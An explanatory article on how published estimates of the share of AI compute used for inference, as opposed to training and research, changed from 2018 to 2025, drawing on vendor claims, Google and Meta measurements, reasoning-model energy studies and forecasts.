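# How estimates of the inference share of AI compute changed from 2018 to 2025

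## Training, inference and the first claims, 2018 to 2021

AI compute is the computing work that AI chips do. AI developers use some of it to make models and some to run them for users. The inference share is the fraction used to run models. Companies and outside researchers have published estimates of this share since 2018. The estimates differ a good deal, partly because the share has changed and partly because people counted different things on different companies' computers.

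An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters using a great many examples. For each example, the model computes an output (the forward pass), the training software compares it with the desired output, and a backward pass calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Inference uses only the forward pass. When somebody uploads a photo or asks a question, the trained model computes an output without changing its parameters.

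Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including unsuccessful experiments and the generation of training data. It also includes the final training runs, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines as "the training runs that directly produced the released versions" of a model. The rest can cost more than the final run. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) guessed that the final run for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, cost around $3 million, and that the whole project, including earlier experiments, cost between $3 million and $10 million. Comparing inference with final runs alone leaves out the experiments and so overstates the inference share.

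### Four units

People state the split between training and inference in operations, energy, power capacity or money, usually choosing whichever they have data on. An engineer can count a model's additions and multiplications from its design. A data-centre operator can meter the electricity used and also knows the power capacity, which is the most power each group of machines may draw, while a cloud customer knows only the amount billed.

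The choice of unit can change whether training or inference counts as the larger use of compute. Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 megawatts (MW) of training machines and 60 MW of inference machines. Inference then has 60 percent of the power capacity. If the training machines run at 90 percent load on average and the inference machines at 50 percent, training draws 36 MW and inference draws 30 MW, so inference uses only about 45 percent of the energy. Such loads are plausible because a training job can run at full load for weeks, while a service needs spare machines for its busiest hour.

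A share measured in dollars can also vary widely depending on whether it uses the owner's cost or the price a customer pays. Carey calculated that the final AlphaGo Zero run would have cost $35 million at the hourly rate Google charged the public for its chips. His $3 million figure is based on a guess that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that.

### OpenAI's 2018 post

The history of these estimates starts with OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018. The post charts the number of operations used to train a selection of well-known AI systems, from the image recogniser AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Over that period the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) Growth has since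 been slower. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

OpenAI's analysts estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper described its model in enough detail, they multiplied the operations per training example by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the chips' rated speed and the length of the run, assuming that the chips had achieved about a third of that speed. They could use both methods for AlexNet. The direct count gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the estimate from two graphics chips running for five or six days gave 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations.) The analysts aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough for a trend that spans five orders of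 magnitude.

OpenAI deliberately measured compute per model instead of total compute because it thought the size of a single training run was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It also thought this number could behave very differently from the total, because for years researchers did not know how to spread one run over many chips. The measure suits OpenAI's question, but the chart cannot be used to estimate the inference share. A laboratory can make its largest run ten times bigger without doing any more training in total, by putting all its chips on one large job instead of running ten small ones side by side.

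Despite the steep rise in training compute shown in the chart, OpenAI wrote in the same post that "the majority of neural net compute today is still spent on inference". It gave no percentage or source for this estimate and did not specify whose computers it covered. "Majority" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. The unit is also a little unclear, since the chart measures operations but the sentence before the estimate is about the price of hardware.

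OpenAI used the claim to argue that the trend in training compute could continue for several more years. It believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. If companies were already using far more chips than that for inference, they could repurpose some of them for training or afford to buy much larger training fleets.

OpenAI's argument doesn't require inference to take a very high share of compute, or even a majority. Two months later, Carey estimated how long the trend could last without mentioning inference. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, assumed the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and compared that with the research budgets of Amazon and Google, which he rounded to $20 billion a year each. He concluded that private companies could keep up for roughly 3.5 to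 4.5 years. When budgets are two thousand times the cost of the largest experiment, it makes little difference whether inference takes 40 percent of compute or 90. OpenAI's remark about inference was background to an argument that holds without it, and is weak evidence for any particular share.

### When inference overtakes training

The post does contain what is needed for a more useful calculation. One of its worked examples is ResNet, an image-recognition network. A forward pass through the version in question takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Training went through 1.2 million images 128 times. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so a training step costs three times as much as a forward pass alone:

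$$11.4\times10^{9}\times 2\times 3\times 1.2\times10^{6}\times 128 \approx 1.05\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

Recognising one image for a user takes only the forward pass, or 11.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 = 2.28 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Dividing the training total by this gives the number of images at which inference catches up:

$$3\times 1.2\times10^{6}\times 128 \approx 460\ \text{million images}$$

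As a rule of thumb, inference uses more compute than the training run once a model has processed three times as much data for users as it did in training, whatever the size of the network. A research model that nobody deploys never reaches that point, but a photo service that handled 10 million images a day would reach it in about six weeks.

Trial runs and retraining both delay the point at which inference compute catches up with training compute. The calculation covers only the final training run. If the developers had first made nine trial runs of the same size, the crossing point would be 4.6 billion images. A company that trains a new ResNet every month has to serve 460 million images every month for inference compute to match training compute.

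OpenAI also counted all operations as equal regardless of numerical precision, which complicates the comparison because inference can often use lower precision than training. De Gelas (2019), in *Intel's Xeon Cascade Lake vs. NVIDIA Turing*, noted that even 8-bit integers are sometimes accurate enough. Lower-precision arithmetic is also faster. The T4, a chip that Nvidia was then selling for inference, peaks at 65 trillion operations per second in the mixed precision common in training and 130 trillion with 8-bit integers, according to AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019). If a model were trained in mixed precision and served with 8-bit integers on the same chip, at those peak rates inference would need some 920 million images to match training in chip time, double the number needed to match it in operations.

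### The Nvidia and Amazon figures

The percentages came from companies that sold chips and computing time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an Nvidia estimate that 80–90 percent of the machine-learning workload was inference, and a claim by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that inference made up 90 percent of machine-learning demand in the cloud. In the sources the paper references, however, both figures are about cost, and the words "workload" and "demand" do not appear.

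The Nvidia figure can be traced back only as far as a March 2019 trade-press story by George Leopold, the same AIwire report that gives the T4's speeds. Leopold quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling inference "the big market", then wrote in his own words that an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the cost of machine learning "at scale" went to inference. The sentence doesn't make clear whether the estimate came from Huang, a colleague or an analyst. *The NVIDIA GPU Tech Conference 2019 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith, 2019) covered Huang's speech that week almost minute by minute, including the pitch for T4 servers and the appearance of an AWS vice president, and recorded no such figure.

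Amazon's claim appears in more sources. Patterson and colleagues cite AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*, a post of 3 December 2019 in which Jeff Barr wrote that, based on what customers had told the company, inference "can account for up to 90%" of the cost of their machine-learning work. A year earlier, Amazon (2018) had left out the "up to", stating in a press release that nine dollars went to inference for every dollar that went to training. But Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, said "up to 90 percent" at the launch event for the same products, as AIwire (2018) reported. In July 2026, an AWS product page still gave inference's share as "up to 90%" of infrastructure spending. None of these statements comes with data or a method.

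The change of nouns matters because "workload" and "demand" could each mean several things. If workload means the number of jobs, inference's share is practically 100 percent, because ResNet has one training job and hundreds of millions of inference requests. If it means operations or machine-hours, the share depends on how heavily people use the model. Cloud demand might mean what customers ask to rent or what they pay for, and both leave out companies that train on their own machines.

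"Cost" is clearer, but Amazon was writing about machine learning "in production", so the ratio excludes customers who are still trying out models and have large training bills but no users. The inference bill also includes idle machines. In the same press release, Amazon describes customers renting whole graphics-chip servers for inference at "relatively low utilization" and offers a service that would cut their inference costs by up to 75 percent. If a customer got the full saving, the nine dollars spent on inference would become $2.25, and the inference share would fall from 90 percent to 69 percent even though the number of predictions served stayed the same.

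Both companies had products to sell. In 2018, Amazon launched that cost-cutting service and announced Inferentia, its own inference chip. Barr's post introduced the first servers to use the chip. Nvidia was promoting the T4. Customers who believe that inference makes up 90% of their bill have good reason to consider a cheaper inference chip. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it explains why the companies advertised the top of the range.

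Nvidia's own sales gave a rather different picture. Two months after Leopold's story, the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, put inference at "well into the double-digit percent" of data-centre revenue and presented this as good news (NVIDIA, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2019). The analyst Karl Freund called inference acceleration "still a small market" in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia surrounds its graphics chips with new computers and AI services* (2019). The two pictures are compatible because much inference did not run on AI chips. According to Microprocessor Report's *Data Centers Accelerate AI Processing* (2019), Intel's general-purpose Xeon processors were the most popular choice for inference in data centres, while Nvidia dominated training. James Hamilton, an AWS engineer, also wrote on his blog Perspectives in late 2018 that most machine learning still ran on general-purpose processors.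 An estimate for these years that counts only AI chips therefore misses much of the inference.

Patterson and colleagues used the two claims, neither of which was about energy, to support a statement that most companies spend more energy on serving a model than on training it. Work at Google, which they cite, partly supports the step from cost to energy. It found that the cost of owning a chip rose almost exactly in line with its power over four generations of Google's chips. But Amazon's customers were describing the cost of renting machines, which they are charged even when a machine sits idle.

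The exact percentage also matters to their argument. They supposed that training takes 10 percent of the energy and serving 90 percent, and pointed out that a model which needs twice the training energy can still lower the total if it cuts serving energy by 20 percent. With those shares, the total falls from 100 to 92 (20 for training plus 72 for serving). At 80 percent serving, the bottom of Nvidia's range, the same trade raises the total to 104 (40 plus 64). The trade saves energy only when serving takes more than about 83 percent of the total. Finding out whether a company is above that level requires measuring its machines, as Google and Meta later did with their own.

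## Google's and Meta's measurements of their own systems, 2019 to 2022

### Three weeks at Google

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) retrospectively adds up the energy that machine learning used at Google during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The total has two parts.

The first part is the energy used by every graphics chip (GPU) and tensor processing unit (TPU, Google's own AI chip) in Google's data centres, along with the servers and network equipment dedicated to them. Nearly all training and most inference ran on these chips, and Google could tell the two kinds of job apart. The second part is inference on general-purpose processors. The team used Google's profiling system to measure how much processor time the software libraries that perform inference used, then converted that time into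 energy using power sensors on the servers. Both parts include data-centre overheads such as cooling.

In each of the three weeks, machine learning used 10–15 percent of Google's energy. About three-fifths of that went to inference and two-fifths to training. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) gives the same split for each year. The count covers research, development and testing as well as production, so 60 percent is inference's share of all the energy Google used for machine learning. Unlike OpenAI's "majority" and the vendors' 80–90 percent, this figure is for a named company and has a stated unit and method.

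Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy in 2020. If the April week was typical, machine learning used 1.5 to 2.3 TWh of that, including 0.6 to 0.9 TWh for training. Training GLaM, the largest language model anyone trained in 2021, took Google 456 megawatt-hours. That is less than 0.1 percent of a year's training energy at that rate, so nearly all of the training energy went to other jobs. Comparing Google's inference energy with GLaM's training energy alone would have given an inference share above 99.9 percent.

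Patterson and colleagues warn that their numbers are probably too high. Some of the inference libraries also do work unrelated to machine learning, and some processors that host TPUs or GPUs may appear in both parts of the count. Both errors make inference look bigger than it was. Some GPU use was for graphics, which could inflate either inference or training. But inference would still exceed training unless at least a third of the apparent inference energy was spurious. Rounding matters more in practice, because "about three-fifths" could mean 57 percent or 63, so the three matching weeks don't rule out a change of a few percentage points. The count also leaves out models that run on people's phones, which the team estimated used at most 0.6 to 0.9 TWh a year worldwide.

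Inference's three-fifths share of machine learning applies only to energy. Machine learning did 70–80 percent of Google's floating-point operations with 10–15 percent of its energy, or 13 to 36 times as many operations per unit of energy as the rest of the company's computing. The gap is this large because AI chips are efficient at arithmetic and jobs such as storing files involve very little of it. Energy and operations can also diverge within machine learning, because fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a single 16-bit operation. Inference's share of operations was probably below three-fifths, since some inference ran on general-purpose processors that do less arithmetic per joule, but Patterson and colleagues give no figure for it.

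### Does it pay to train more and serve for less?

The trade in Patterson and colleagues' 2021 paper, which doubles training energy to cut serving energy by 20 percent, reduces total energy only if serving accounts for more than 83 percent of it. The total falls from 100 to 92 with the assumed 10/90 split between training and serving, but rises to 128 with the 40/60 split that Google measured, because training rises from 40 to 80 while serving falls only from 60 to 48. To break even at the measured split, serving energy would have to fall by two-thirds.

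That doesn't make it a bad trade for every model at Google. The company-wide split adds together models that serve billions of people and experiments that never reach a user, and a single model can be far from the average. Suppose a company has two models and uses 100 units of energy:

| | Training | Serving | Total | Total after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model | 5 | 45 | 50 | 46 |
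| Little-used model | 35 | 15 | 50 | 82 |
| Company | 40 | 60 | 100 | 128 |

The company should make the trade only for the popular model, which lowers its total to 96. It can't tell this from the company-wide 40/60 split. The total also depends on which part of the training energy doubles. If half of the company's 40 units of training energy goes to experiments and only the final runs double, making the trade for both models brings the total to 108 instead of 128.

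The 2022 article makes a better case for using energy up front. Google used 7.5 megawatt-hours on an automated search for a more efficient model design. Using that design to train one large model, an experimental chatbot called Meena, saved about 15 times as much energy. The saving came entirely from training, so the case doesn't depend on the inference share.

### Meta's fleet and its six models

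Meta first published splits for individual models and for its whole fleet of AI machines in *Sustainable AI*, a preprint by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2021). The version presented at the MLSys conference in 2022 has the same numbers.

Wu and colleagues report that, across the fleet, roughly 10 percent of power capacity goes to experimentation, 20 percent to training and 70 percent to inference. Experimentation means trying out ideas on a research cluster, where the median experiment took 1.5 GPU-days. Training means preparing a promising model on full production data, which took a median of about three GPU-days. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the split or say which date it describes.

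Meta's team measured the energy used by six models that together accounted for the vast majority of the company's inference compute, and converted it into carbon emissions. One was a language model for translation, and the other five were recommendation models, which decide what to show each user. For the translation model, 65 percent of emissions came from inference and 35 percent from training, including experiments. For the recommendation models, the split was about even. These are also shares of energy if training and inference ran on equally clean electricity.

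Meta's recommendation models served billions of people but needed as much energy for training as for inference, because the company kept updating their parameters on recent data to keep them current. The team counted inference and these updates over the same period as the main training. Meta also retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week. As with the monthly ResNet in the earlier example, frequent retraining keeps training's share high however popular the service is. In a follow-up, *Beyond Efficiency*, Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024) rounded the ratio of training to inference to 1:2 for translation and 1:1 for recommendation, and noted that the exact ratio depends on how often a company needs to develop new models.

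For one recommendation model, RM1, Meta also counted the energy used to store training data and feed it to the machines. Data accounted for 31 percent of the total, experimentation and training for 29 percent, and inference for 40 percent. Without data, inference's share is 58 percent. But most of Meta's data ingestion was for training, so it would be reasonable to count the data energy as training, which leaves inference at 40 percent. Google's count included only servers and network equipment dedicated to AI chips, so it presumably left out most of the company's data storage. A wider count would have lowered Google's three-fifths share for inference as well.

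Engineering can change the inference share even more than accounting can. Meta's engineers cut the energy needed to serve the translation model by a factor of about 810. Storing frequently used intermediate results reduced it by a factor of 6.7, moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs by 10.1, and lower-precision arithmetic and better software by another 12. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether the 65 percent figure describes the model after all this work. If it does, inference would have accounted for more than 99.9 percent with the original version at the same traffic, although Meta would probably not have deployed the model that widely if it had used so much energy.

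Meta's training capacity also grew faster than its inference capacity, by a factor of 2.9 compared with 2.5 over eighteen months. If the 10:20:70 split describes the end of this period and capacity for experiments grew at the same rate as training, inference would have fallen from 73 to 70 percent of capacity. Use was rising quickly at the time, with the number of predictions Meta made each day more than doubling in three years, to trillions. Rapid growth in use therefore does not by itself raise the inference share.

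### Why 60 percent and 70 percent measure different things

It is tempting to treat Google's 60 percent and Meta's 70 percent as two readings of one quantity that roughly agree. But Google measured the energy its machines used, while Meta reported the power its machines were entitled to draw. The figures for Meta's own models suggest how much this matters:

| What the figure covers | Unit | Inference share |
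|---|---|---|
| Google, all machine learning | Energy | about 60% |
| Meta, all AI machines | Power capacity | about 70% |
| Meta, translation model | Carbon from electricity use | 65% |
| Meta, five recommendation models | Carbon from electricity use | about 50% |
| Meta, RM1 including data | Energy | 40% |

If six models accounted for nearly all of Meta's inference, and inference used no more than 65 percent of the energy for any of them, then it is very unlikely to have used 70 percent of the company's AI energy. Its share was more likely between 50 and 65 percent, and counting experiments on models that Meta never deployed would lower it. For inference to have 70 percent of capacity but use 65 percent of energy, the training and experimentation machines must run at about 1.3 times the average load of the inference machines, or 2.3 times if inference uses 50 percent.

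A difference of that size is plausible because a service needs spare machines for its busiest hour. Meta's load followed a daily cycle, and in quiet hours its software made as many as a quarter of its web servers available for other jobs, including training. If inference machines are reused in the same way, they count as inference capacity all day but use part of their energy for training.

Training machines are not always busy either. Most experiments on Meta's research cluster kept their GPUs only 30–50 percent utilised. Converting Meta's 70 percent into a figure comparable with Google's 60 percent would require the average power draw of each group of machines, which Wu and colleagues don't give. Even then, the two figures would describe companies with different products, and Patterson and colleagues expected the numbers to vary from one company to another.

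### What the machines were doing

Both companies' figures come from the years before chatbots had a mass audience, when most AI compute went to ranking, advertising, translation and recognising the content of images and text. Gupta, Wu and colleagues reported in *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019) that recommendation models took about 79 percent of the processor time spent on AI inference in a Facebook production data centre. According to *Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems* (2020), these models also accounted for over half of the company's training demand. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021) reports that the rest of the inference was mainly image, video and language understanding, much of it for finding objectionable content.

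A recommendation model makes a very large number of predictions, each of which takes little compute. When someone opens a feed, there may be thousands of posts to choose from. A light model shortens the list, a heavier one estimates how likely the user is to click on each remaining post, and the user sees the few dozen with the highest scores. Each estimate is a single number, and the whole process has to finish within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Meta reached trillions of predictions a day this way, so the number of predictions is a poor measure of the compute used.

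Google ran a broader mix of models. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists what its TPUs were running in April 2019, the month of the first energy measurement. Recommendation models and similar networks used 27 percent of the chips, and networks of the kind common in image recognition used 24 percent. Recurrent networks and Transformers, both common in language work, used 21 percent each. Google's recommendation models served advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store, and the advertising models alone handled well over 100,000 requests per second. In a February 2020 breakdown of chips used only for inference, Transformers used 28 percent, all of it for BERT, a model for analysing text. Large language models first appear in October 2022, a year and a half after the last of the three measured weeks. They then made up 31 percent of training on Google's TPU v4 chips.

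People have since used these figures as evidence about much later systems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) states that inference often substantially outweighs training for frontier large language models, citing Google's 60 percent and Meta's 65 percent. It describes Google's figure as covering the company's machine-learning energy "between 2019 and 2021", but the figure comes from three separate weeks. It also calls Meta's translation model "their LLM". The claim about frontier models may well be right, but these figures are poor support for it. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) is more careful, noting that the historical comparisons predate widespread consumer use of large language models.

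## Chatbots, reasoning models and the forecasts they prompted, 2022 to 2025

A recommendation model makes one pass through its network for each prediction, but a chatbot makes one for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 500-word answer takes more than 600 passes. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and over 2.6 billion a day a year later, the technology site TechSpot reported.

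Google instead counts the tokens its products process. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the monthly total at 9.7 trillion in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Some of that growth may come from longer outputs. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*.

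The Decoder later objected that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real usage. That is a fair criticism of tokens as a measure of popularity, but the inference share depends on computing effort. The bigger problem is that a token from a small model takes much less compute than a token from a large one, and Pichai didn't break the total down by model. He also gave no figure for the growth of Google's research compute. He had a commercial interest in the total, since the same keynote promoted a chip designed for inference and a model at less than half the price of its rivals.

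### Longer answers

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach the model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 83 percent. Using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent, but took about a thousand times as much inference as a single attempt.

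Companies had mostly lacked a reason to use more inference compute on each question, and this gave them one. But OpenAI found that o1's accuracy also rose with more reinforcement learning, so companies had a reason to use more compute for training too.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers in the right format. The answers grew steadily longer during training, although no one had asked for long answers, while accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

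Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared 44 models with reasoning on and off, each on the same hardware. Reasoning multiplied GPU energy use by 3.7 on average. Eight of the 44 models scored lower with reasoning on, partly because they reached the limit on answer length before finishing.

*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reported a much larger multiple, 30, from the AI Energy Score project's tests of 40 open models. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) found multiples from about 5 to 97, depending on the task. At the low end, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a model that wrote only 21 to 75 percent more tokens with reasoning on. Its energy per token hardly changed, so nearly all the extra energy came from the extra tokens.

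| Comparison | Energy with reasoning, as a multiple of energy without |
|---|---|
| One model, MATH-500 mathematics problems | 1.2 |
| The same model, AIME problems | 1.8 |
| 44 on/off pairs, seven tests (average) | 3.7 |
| 40 open models, mixed prompts (average) | 30 |
| One model, coding test (highest result) | 97 |

Much of the gap between 3.7 and 30 probably comes from differences in the questions. The AI Energy Score prompts included simple questions, such as which team won the Super Bowl in a given year, that a model without reasoning can answer in a few words. Yang and Armour used mostly hard tests, where a model tends to write out some working even with reasoning off. The AI Energy Score project also compared reasoning models with different models that had no reasoning mode.

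For hard problems, 3.7 may be too low. Yang and Armour capped answers at 32,000 tokens or fewer, and with reasoning on, 17 percent of answers hit the cap. When they raised the cap for four models, energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. Late tokens also took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy each as tokens in the first 8,000. The software keeps data in memory for every token so far, so a chip can work on fewer long answers at once.

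These multiples apply to answers that use reasoning, not to a company's whole inference bill. If one answer in ten uses reasoning and the other nine stay the same, a multiple of 3.7 raises the total by 27 percent, and a multiple of 30 nearly quadruples it.

Reasoning can also reduce the compute needed for each token, because a smaller model can reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques cut the compute needed for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, roughly tenfold for the same performance. If a lab gets that saving by shrinking the model and its training data equally, the model is about 3.2 times smaller and each token takes about 3.2 times less compute. Answers that would take 3.7 times as much compute on the old model then take only about 1.2 times as much on the new one.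 OpenAI's inference demand may still have risen a lot, but longer answers don't necessarily mean that it did.

### The case for equal spending

In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* compared this rate, about 36 trillion tokens a year, with the roughly 10 trillion tokens then used to train a model. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a year of inference and a training run used similar amounts of compute. The comparison covers only one training run and leaves out experiments, but Epoch AI argued that the similarity was not a coincidence.

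A lab can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more compute for each answer. It can also swap one for the other. A small model trained on extra data can match a larger one and is cheaper to run, while a weaker model can catch up by making many attempts at each question. Suppose performance depends on training compute *T* and total inference compute *I*, for a given number of answers, as

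$$P = T^{a}\times I^{b}$$

If the lab raises *T* by 1 percent, it can cut *I* by about *a*/*b* percent and keep performance the same. The extra training costs 0.01*T* and the cut saves 0.01(*a*/*b*)*I*. The swap is worth making until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{T}{I}=\frac{a}{b}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute without changing performance, and total compute is lowest when training and inference use the same amount. In Epoch AI's example, a lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same performance with 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. If a tenfold increase in training allowed a hundredfold cut in inference, *a*/*b* would be 2 and training should get two-thirds of the compute.

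Epoch AI took its exchange rate from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that most techniques cut either training or inference compute about tenfold while raising the other somewhat more than tenfold. When answers are easy to check, however, repeated attempts can cut training compute up to a thousandfold in exchange for up to a millionfold more inference compute. At that rate, training should get two-thirds of the compute.

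Epoch AI concluded only that neither training nor inference should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more, which allows any inference share from about 9 to 91 percent. Google's measured 60 percent and Amazon's 90 percent both fall within that range.

The argument implies that more users alone shouldn't raise the inference share in the long run. If the number of users doubles, so does spending on inference, which makes it worthwhile for the lab to train more and make each answer cheaper until *T*/*I* is back at *a*/*b*. Reasoning could raise the inference share by making extra inference more productive, which increases *b*, but reinforcement learning made extra training more productive as well. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, notes that an analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the benefit of reasoning models to the training and half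 to the longer reasoning.

All this assumes that labs can still make the swap at the margin. Epoch AI thought its conclusion would most likely fail if labs exhausted the known ways of reducing inference compute, after which more demand would mean more inference. It also assumed that labs know future demand when they decide how much to train. I doubt anyone at OpenAI could have planned with much confidence for messages to rise nearly sixfold in one year, and a lab that underestimates demand ends up with a higher inference share than it would have chosen. The formula also doesn't determine how much compute should go to experiments.

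### Inference inside research

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that a lab runs as part of its own training programme. The computation is the same, but the second kind counts as research compute. Reasoning models increased both kinds of inference.

Reinforcement learning needs rollouts, outputs that the model generates during training for software to score. At each step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek's model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Length limits kept the total to at most about 210 billion tokens, or roughly two days of OpenAI's output in early 2024.

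The share of reinforcement learning that counts as inference depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the total. But chips do arithmetic more slowly when they generate text. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20 percent in reinforcement learning, because it involves so much inference. If chips ran at 10 percent of peak while generating and 30 percent while learning, generation would take half of the chip time.

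Rollouts used little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The article cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the training budget.

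Labs also use models to write synthetic training data for other models, and their researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August 2026. In November, OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million of AI in 250 working days, though the compute presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price. At Google, token use by internal developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to over three trillion a day in May. The May rate is equivalent to about 3 percent of the company's published monthly total, and many of those developers presumably work on ordinary products.

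Growth in research can cancel out a great deal of growth in use. Suppose a lab spends 30 units of compute on inference for users and 70 on research, and inference then grows tenfold, to 300:

| Research compute | Inference | Research | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 300 | 70 | 81% |
| Grows fivefold | 300 | 350 | 46% |
| Grows tenfold | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A forecast of the share therefore needs a forecast of research compute as well as one of demand.

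### Three expectations

In their 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues at Meta wrote that developing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) takes up to hundreds of thousands of chips and that serving it to users takes "many more". They gave no percentage or calculation, and they compared inference with the development of one model, not with all of a company's research.

Epoch AI's allocation argument implies that training and inference will use roughly equal compute. The most detailed forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimates how a leading lab modelled on OpenAI would divide its chips, and assigns most of the compute to research. Dean wrote it as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

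| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| AI agents for research | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI outputs | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |

Dean expected the number of chips serving users to grow from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100s to 2 million even as their share fell. In the scenario, the lab delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research, and automated researchers need many chips for experiments. The 13 percent figure depends on those events. Dean called this part of his forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

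His starting point is slightly better supported. He took Altman's statement, which he reports as 100 billion words a day and Epoch AI reports as 100 billion tokens, and assumed that output roughly tripled by the middle of 2024 and then roughly quadrupled when o1 arrived. This came to about 2 trillion tokens a day, averaged over the year and including input, which he judged consistent with 75,000 chips. The check relies on his guesses about growth, the size of the models and how efficiently the chips ran.

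Dean's figures are shares of chips, weighted by speed. He assumed that chips serving users reach about 10 percent of their peak speed, compared with 30 percent for the lab's compute overall. On those assumptions, serving users took about a third of the chips in 2024 but about a tenth of the operations.

The split is also very different if inference means any running of a trained model. Counting synthetic data, research agents and monitoring along with serving users, inference's share is 56 percent for 2024 and 45 percent for late 2027, excluding rollouts. A seller of inference chips could cite the 45 percent, since chips used to generate training data bring in sales just as chips used to serve customers do. The 13 percent matters more to a lab's investors, because only that part of the compute serves paying users.

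## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending shows, 2024 to 2026

Dean forecast that a leading lab would use a third of its chips to serve users in 2024. OpenAI's reported spending suggests a slightly lower share, measured in money instead of chips. In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that The Information and The New York Times later described. From their reports, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, or 26 percent of the total. OpenAI owned few AI chips at the time, so these figures are cloud bills.

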